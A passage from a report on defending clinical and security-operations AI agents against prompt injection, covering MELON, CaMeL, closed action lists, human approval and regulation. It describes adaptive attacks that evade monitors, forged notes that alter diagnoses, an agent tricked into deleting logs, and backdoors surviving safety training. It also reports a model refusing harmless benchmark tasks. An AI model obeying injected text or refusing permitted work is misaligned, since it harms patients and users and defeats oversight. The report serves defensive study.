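Another defence, MELON, checks the agent's behaviour instead of the wording. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the data. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from an injection. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when it had no information about how the defence worked. When given that information, it produced attacks that stayed inactive during the summary run and succeeded 95% of the time.

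The language-model filter that Koutidis and colleagues tested caught most attacks but was slow, because each input that passed it needed three model calls, one each to check the input, analyse it and check the answer. The team also tried two arrangements that needed less computation. One used a small model, and the other used a fixed check for disguised characters and encoded text.

| Arrangement | Attacks detected | Median response time |
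|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0.31 seconds |
| Full filter | 94.5% | 14.14 seconds |
| Fixed check, then full filter | 95.0% | 14.11 seconds |
| Small model, then full filter for suspicious inputs only | 58.0% | 0.18 seconds |

The fixed check saved little time because most log lines are harmless and still went through the full filter. The small model was fast because it let most inputs skip the filter, including many attacks. These times were measured on one desktop computer, and faster hardware would shorten them. Even 14 seconds may not matter if an analyst takes several minutes to approve the response.

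### Separating instructions from untrusted text

Developers can mark which parts of the input to trust, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. Both methods rely on the model to follow the markings or the repeated request. Nasr and colleagues tested them on the AgentDojo benchmark. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

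CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, works even if the model does not notice the attack. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to read a cardiologist's letter and book a follow-up on the date it gives:

1. A planning model sees only the doctor's request. It writes a short program that reads the letter, finds the date and books an appointment for this patient.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns the date.
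3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against fixed rules. The date may go to the booking system, for example, but the patient's address may not go to an outside email account.

If the letter also contains an instruction to email the patient's record to someone, the second model may try to follow it, but the model has no tool for sending email and the program has no step that does so. The letter can still supply a false date, because the program needs a date from it. Kearns notes in *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) that CaMeL solved most AgentDojo tasks with provable security, with some loss of usefulness.

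The design suits tasks that a planner can set out before reading any untrusted text. It would be less suited to the general-practice agent that Armitage described, because that agent arranges whatever tests an incoming letter calls for. A developer could limit the agent to a short list of safe tests and send other requests to a doctor.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a wider set of design patterns based on the same principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. In one pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their output. In another, a separate model call handles each document, so a poisoned letter can't change how the system processes the others. All these patterns require the developer to know in advance which actions a task needs.

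### A closed list of security responses

Koutidis and colleagues built a system that restricts what a model can do after an alert. Suppose it reports repeated password guessing from one network address:

1. The model chooses an action from a closed list of six: block an address, stop a program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from a prepared template.
2. It supplies the detail the action needs, in this case the address to block.
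3. Ordinary software rejects any action that is not on the list and any detail in the wrong format. Text containing a command would fail here because it isn't a valid network address.
4. The software puts the address into a fixed command template for the machine's operating system.
5. It checks the finished command for forbidden programs and characters before the machine runs it. Other limits prevent a flood of actions or repeated action against one target.

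The model never writes commands, so an attacker can't get a command run just by planting it in a log, as in Shah's tests. But the format check accepts any valid address, so if false evidence leads the model to block the hospital's laboratory system, the request will pass every check. The software would also need a list of machines it must never disconnect. Canale's fixed policy applies the same idea at an earlier stage by limiting which alerts a triage model may close.

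In a live test, the team simulated three kinds of intrusion, and the model proposed 41 actions. All 36 of its responses to password guessing were correct. When an intruder ran a malicious program, the model named the wrong target, in a format the checks would have rejected. When an intruder used a stolen account, the model proposed four times to block the intruder's address but never to disable the account.

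Those four proposals were on the list and correctly formatted. Blocking the address would have done no harm, but the intruder could have returned from another one. A closed list therefore limits the damage from a bad choice, but the model can still choose wrongly. The system held all 41 actions for human approval and carried out none, so the test did not show how the safeguards perform when responses run automatically.

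### A clinical workflow with less access

Kearns tested a similar approach on software that writes medical reports, including reports on possible COVID-19 cases. In the original version, one agent had every tool, and the user's browser held the data that went into its prompt. The redesigned version divides the work among four agents, each with only the data and tools it needs. The hospital's server builds the prompts, and software blocks any call to a tool that is not on the agent's list. A filter screens the initial request.

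Kearns attacked both versions through three routes: text in retrieved X-ray records, text in the patient's clinical notes, and requests that a logged-in user altered between the browser and the server. Each route had 20 attacks, which Kearns ran on five small models.

| Attack route | Original version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved X-ray records | 31% | 10% |
| Clinical notes | 42% | 25% |
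| Altered browser request | 59% | Not tested, because the design removes this route |

A user who can also write clinical notes could still attack through those. The results differ much more by the attacker's goal:

| Attacker's goal | Original version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through clinical notes | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through X-ray records | 48.0% | 20.0% |
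| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse a tool | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 40.0% | 0% |

The redesigned version never disclosed a patient record. In six of the seven cases where it prevented tool misuse, the model still attempted the call and the software blocked it. Lee, Banerjee and Lee tested checks that work at the same point, before access to identifiers.

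Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the COVID-19 result. Restricting tools did little to stop them, because stating a diagnosis is part of the agent's job. Two false physician's notes worked on every model in both versions. Kearns suggests, but has not tested, having software copy the image classifier's result into the report after the model finishes writing and flag any sentence that disagrees with it. This would protect a result that comes from another tool. The check by Sakib and colleagues against the patient's findings could cover some other diagnoses.

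The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the redesign, because the original version was unusually easy to attack. Kearns also wrote both the attacks and the filter, did not test an adaptive attacker, and grouped the attacks by goal only after seeing the results. Still, the difference between the results for misused tools and changed diagnoses is large enough to take seriously.

### What restrictions cost

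Restrictions can block legitimate work. Koutidis's closed list has no separate action for installing a security update or restoring earlier settings, so developers would have to prepare these in advance or leave them to staff.

Training can cause a similar problem if it makes a model too suspicious. Chen, Peng and colleagues compared models on DTap and on AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents must change their plans in response to what they read.

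| Model | DTap attacks that succeeded | DTap tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no defence | 50.8% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 7.6% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | 71.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.2% | 58.2% | 70.0% |

Opus 5 was the hardest to attack but completed the fewest tasks. The team attributes much of its low AgentDyn score to refusals of harmless requests. AgentDyn is small, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 differ by only eight of its 60 tasks. The DTap comparison is also imperfect because the models did not all run in the same agent software.

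SecPO improved resistance to attacks without a clear loss of usefulness, so the two goals do not always conflict. Some filters, however, make a model less useful and still fail to stop most attacks. Adding Model Armor to Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 74.2% to 58.8%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 90% of the time.

Kearns's redesigned workflow was more accurate than the original, possibly because its smaller tasks were easier for the models. With the redesign, 86.5% of reports met all the criteria, compared with 72.5% before. The typical report took 5 to 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report, and for most models the cost rose by no more than 20%. A hospital could easily accept the added time and cost for a report that a doctor will read later. It might not accept frequent refusals, because staff who can't get their work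 done with the approved assistant may turn to one that the security team doesn't know about.

### When approval becomes a formality

Human approval works only if the reviewer has the time and evidence to recognise a bad proposal. The competition attacks were meant to leave no sign in the agent's reply. The agent's log of tool calls could reveal them, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

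The number of requests also affects how well human review works. Suppose a security team receives 200 proposed actions a day and spends 30 seconds on each, or an hour and 40 minutes in total. If one proposal in 1,000 comes from an attack, the team will see a malicious proposal about every five days. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time, so a high accuracy rate doesn't show that the reviewer is checking the proposals.

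A team can test whether reviewers really check the model's proposals by occasionally adding a harmful one that the software will not carry out even if someone approves it. If reviewers approve eight out of ten of these, approval is mostly a formality. The team could then require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse and put fixed limits on the rest.

The approval screen also needs to show what will happen. If a deceived model writes the description, it may leave out the harmful part. Ordinary software can instead display the details of the tool call, such as the patient, drug and dose, next to the original text that prompted it.

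Seeing the original text helps less when the text is false but convincing. A forged letter from a specialist may deceive a doctor for the same reasons it deceived the model. If the letter recommends a dangerous drug, the doctor would need to confirm that with the specialist, using contact details from the hospital's directory rather than the letter.

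## What law and official guidance require

Most of the official text written specifically about attacks on AI models is guidance, which makes recommendations but isn't binding. Regulators can penalise companies and hospitals for breaking binding rules, but the ones already in force are mostly general rules about medical devices and patient data.

| Text | Who has to act | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
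|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of US device law | Companies seeking approval for connected medical devices | Yes | In force since March 2023 |
| FDA guidance on device security and decision support | Makers of devices and clinical software | No | Final versions issued in early 2026 |
| HIPAA Security and Privacy Rules | Hospitals, insurers and suppliers that handle PHI for them | Yes | In force |
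| Proposed update to the Security Rule | The same organisations | Not yet | Final version projected for July 2027 |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Yes, once it applies | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST, NCSC and joint agency guidance | Anyone who builds or runs these systems | No | Published in 2025 and 2026 |

### When clinical software counts as a device in the US

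The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including some software. Section 524B covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that wants to sell one must show FDA how it meets the law's security requirements. It must also list the device's software components and plan how it will handle flaws found after sale, according to the security firm Blue Goat Cyber. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's advice on this law, says that failing to ensure a cyber device's security is a prohibited act.

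FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026) is final guidance that replaces a June 2025 version. Its security objectives cover devices that contain AI, but its recommendations aren't binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is suggested but not required.

Section 524B does not apply to software that isn't a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that decision support falls outside the definition if it meets four conditions:

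1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as laboratory results, discharge summaries and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

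FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for that review. It cites automation bias as a reason.

An AI note writer shows how small changes to a product can move it across the line:

| What the software does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Drafts a note from what the doctor and patient said | Probably administrative support, so not a device |
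| Gives the doctor treatment options and shows the guideline behind each | Not a device, if it meets all four conditions |
| Measures a suspected tumour on a scan | Device |
| Predicts whether the patient will have a heart attack in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Recommends treatment directly to the patient | Device |

The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the FDA has treated some documentation tools as administrative support, but says it is still unclear how the agency views the full range of them.

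None of the four conditions concerns who could have written the text the software reads, so an assistant that summarises a forged referral letter for a doctor could meet them all. FDA recommends that software alert the professional to missing, corrupted or unexpected data, but a well-made forgery may not trigger such an alert and may also deceive the doctor.

### What HIPAA adds

HIPAA applies whether or not the software is a medical device. Its Security Rule requires hospitals, and suppliers that handle protected health information for them, to assess the risks to electronic patient data, control access to it, keep audit records and protect it from improper alteration. A hospital that connects a language model to its records has to include the model in this risk assessment, although the rule does not set out tests for language models.

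The Privacy Rule requires reasonable efforts to limit the use of PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose. Disclosures to clinicians for treatment, and their requests for treatment purposes, are exempt, but the hospital must still decide which staff need which kinds of data. A billing assistant that opens therapy notes is therefore a clearer problem than a doctor's assistant that reads too much of the chart of one of the doctor's own patients. Lee, Banerjee and Lee found that agents can open identifiers without showing them in their answers, so a hospital can't check compliance from the answers alone.

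In January 2025, the US health department proposed a stronger HIPAA Security Rule in response to a rise in large data breaches (Bourque, 2026, *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*). The proposed safeguards include multi-factor authentication, encryption and vulnerability scanning, according to the law firm Clark Hill. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments. The department had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026. It now projects July 2027 and has reclassified the work from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which notes that the new date isn't fixed.

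The delay matters more for ordinary intrusions than for attacks on models. A second login check might have stopped the Change Healthcare intrusion. It would also hinder attackers who use a clinician's stolen login to plant false records in an agent's memory, but it would not stop a forged letter that arrives by fax.

### The EU's duty to resist attacks

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. Model poisoning corrupts a pre-trained component, such as a downloaded model file. Adversarial examples are the altered inputs used in evasion attacks. Confidentiality attacks could include extracting patient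 data that a model learned in training.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists deliberate attacks separately from the duty to cope with ordinary errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes deliberate attacks from natural changes in the data a model receives, such as those a hospital's new scanner could cause.

The list does not include prompt injection by name, although an injected instruction is clearly an attempt to alter a system's output. Misleading text from a patient is harder to classify, because the hospital authorised the patient to send messages. No court has had to settle the question, because the duty does not apply yet.

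Under the EU AI Act, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act separately lists some health uses as high-risk, including emergency triage of patients. An AI note-writing tool with no medical purpose would usually fall outside both groups, much as it does in the US. Most security operations center (SOC) tools would too, because the Act's introduction excludes components used only for cybersecurity from its definition of safety components.

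The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed these duties because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing products were late. The duties now apply to the separately listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already on sale before the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to launch early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

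The rules for devices may change again before they apply. The July regulation removed machinery from the products to which the Act's duties apply directly, but kept medical devices. It also lets the Commission limit duties that device law already covers equally well. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union (2026).

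In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the trade association MedTech Europe supports such a change. It argues that makers of cancer-detection software must already prove clinical validity and monitor safety after sale, so a separate AI assessment would repeat the work without making patients safer. That is a fair objection to duplicate paperwork, but testing clinical validity on ordinary slides would not reveal the weakness that Wang and colleagues exploited with a faint noise pattern. If device law becomes the main framework, its assessments will need to include deliberate attacks.

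### Guidance for security teams

NIST's taxonomy gives security teams a common vocabulary for attacks on AI models. It treats predictive models, such as malware classifiers, separately from generative ones, and sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge and by the stage at which they occur. A team can use it to check whether a supplier tested for the attacks that matter to them. For example, a supplier might have tested for altered files but not for text planted in logs. The taxonomy is voluntary and does not set a pass mark.

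The NCSC's comparison with SQL injection matters in practice because a tester can confirm that a developer has fixed an SQL injection flaw, whereas developers can only lower the chance that prompt injection succeeds and limit the damage. David C therefore advises that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

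In one of its examples, a company gives an agent wide permissions so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and also "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The guidance recommends several limits that would help here:

- The operator, not the agent, decides which actions need human approval.
- Agents cannot write to logs, and any request to delete logs waits for a person.
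- Agents receive only the permissions a task requires, and credentials for high-impact actions expire quickly.
- Tests before and after launch include red teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses.

The agencies also recommend that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and that a person join them in approving high-risk ones. This could help when one agent malfunctions, but it is weaker against injected text that all the agents read, as Sakib and colleagues found with Llama.

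Taken literally, the advice to avoid sensitive tasks would rule out agents that disable accounts in a SOC and most agents that work in health records, where nearly all the data is sensitive. Yet Bettelheim reported that some health organisations already have agents in production. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave more permissive advice on cyber defence, encouraging organisations to keep adopting AI and to begin with lower-risk uses before giving agents more freedom.

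### Testing against attack before clinical use

None of the US rules described here requires a hospital's AI to pass a specific test of resistance to attack before clinical use. FDA expects device makers to show that their security controls work, which could include such tests, but this does not apply to an AI note-writing tool outside device review. HIPAA requires a risk assessment and leaves the method to the hospital. In the EU, Article 15 will require suitable measures without specifying which attacks to test or what attack success rate is acceptable. The researchers who got chatbots to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy also note that existing rules do not require adversarial testing.

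Goh and colleagues propose a sequence of checks that hospitals could adopt voluntarily. The supplier documents where the training data and the model came from. The hospital's security team verifies those records and checks that someone has tested the model for backdoors. A clinical committee then oversees tests of medical reasoning. If a model fails these tests after passing the earlier checks, the hospital investigates, because the failure could indicate tampering. A model that passes starts with narrow tasks.

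They argue that complex reasoning tasks are more likely than exam questions to expose a poisoned model. Such tasks may reveal a false medical belief, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test. They also cite research by Anthropic in which planted backdoors survived later safety training, so a hospital can't assume that its own fine-tuning will remove a backdoor.

The main argument for mandatory testing is that hospitals can't easily do it themselves. A small hospital doesn't have a team of skilled attackers, while a supplier can test once for all its customers. Ordinary benchmarks don't help hospitals detect poisoning, since Alber's poisoned models scored as well as clean ones. Without a rule, a supplier that tests thoroughly and publishes bad results may lose sales to one that doesn't test.

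The main argument against requiring a test is that it could give false reassurance. Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all attacks in its original tests but very few once attackers adapted. The joint agency guidance warns that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. A pass would also go out of date whenever the supplier changed the model, its instructions or its tools.

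Testing for rare failures is expensive. To be 95% confident that an attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a success, because an attack that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of failing 3,000 times in a row (0.999^3,000). The result would still cover only attacks like the ones tested. High costs could keep small suppliers out of the market or encourage companies to design products that narrowly avoid counting as medical devices.

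These objections apply more strongly to a single pass mark for the model than to a duty to test it and publish the method, the number of attempts and the success rate. Regulators could demand more certainty about the surrounding software than about the model, because a tester can confirm that the health record system rejects an unsigned drug order whatever the model writes. That result stays valid when the supplier updates the model, as long as the check doesn't change.

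### Reporting and tracking weaknesses in models

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it privately to the company, so that the company can fix it before the details become public. The flaw often gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that security teams use to check whether their products are affected.

Some flaws in AI products, such as EchoLeak, already go through this process. But Microsoft fixed only its own product. Language models still tend to follow instructions in an email, and other products may have the same weakness.

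A model's tendency to fail when given certain text doesn't fit easily into a catalogue of software flaws. The failure may occur in one attempt out of 50, depend on the wording and affect every product built on the same model. The supplier may also change a hosted model without giving customers a new version number. Blocking one reported text may not help, because an attacker can reword it.

Companies also disagree about whether such weaknesses count as security flaws. Google's reward programme did not cover the bypasses of Model Armor that Shah reported. Google may have good reason not to pay for each bypass, since anyone could generate thousands of variations on the same text, and the exclusion doesn't show that it ignored the problem. But customers buy a guardrail to stop such attacks, so they need to know if it fails against every attack in a realistic set. They may never hear of the failure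 if the report earns no reward and leads to no public entry.

Legal duties cover only part of this gap. Section 524B requires a plan for handling flaws found after sale, but only for cyber devices. HIPAA requires hospitals to notify patients after a breach of unsecured PHI, which would cover many leaks of medical records. That duty would not apply to a false opioid dose in a note, like the one Mindgard found, if no data reached the wrong person.

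The joint agency guidance acknowledges that shared information about threats to agents is still immature, and that existing catalogues may miss attacks specific to agents. It recommends that developers, agencies and users collect and share reports. A report that a hospital could act on would need to name the model and product, describe the agent's permissions, and give the number of attempts and successes. It would also need to state whether the supplier changed the model, blocked one text or removed a permission. The hospital could then suspend the affected tool, such as automatic drug orders, and keep using the assistant for summaries.
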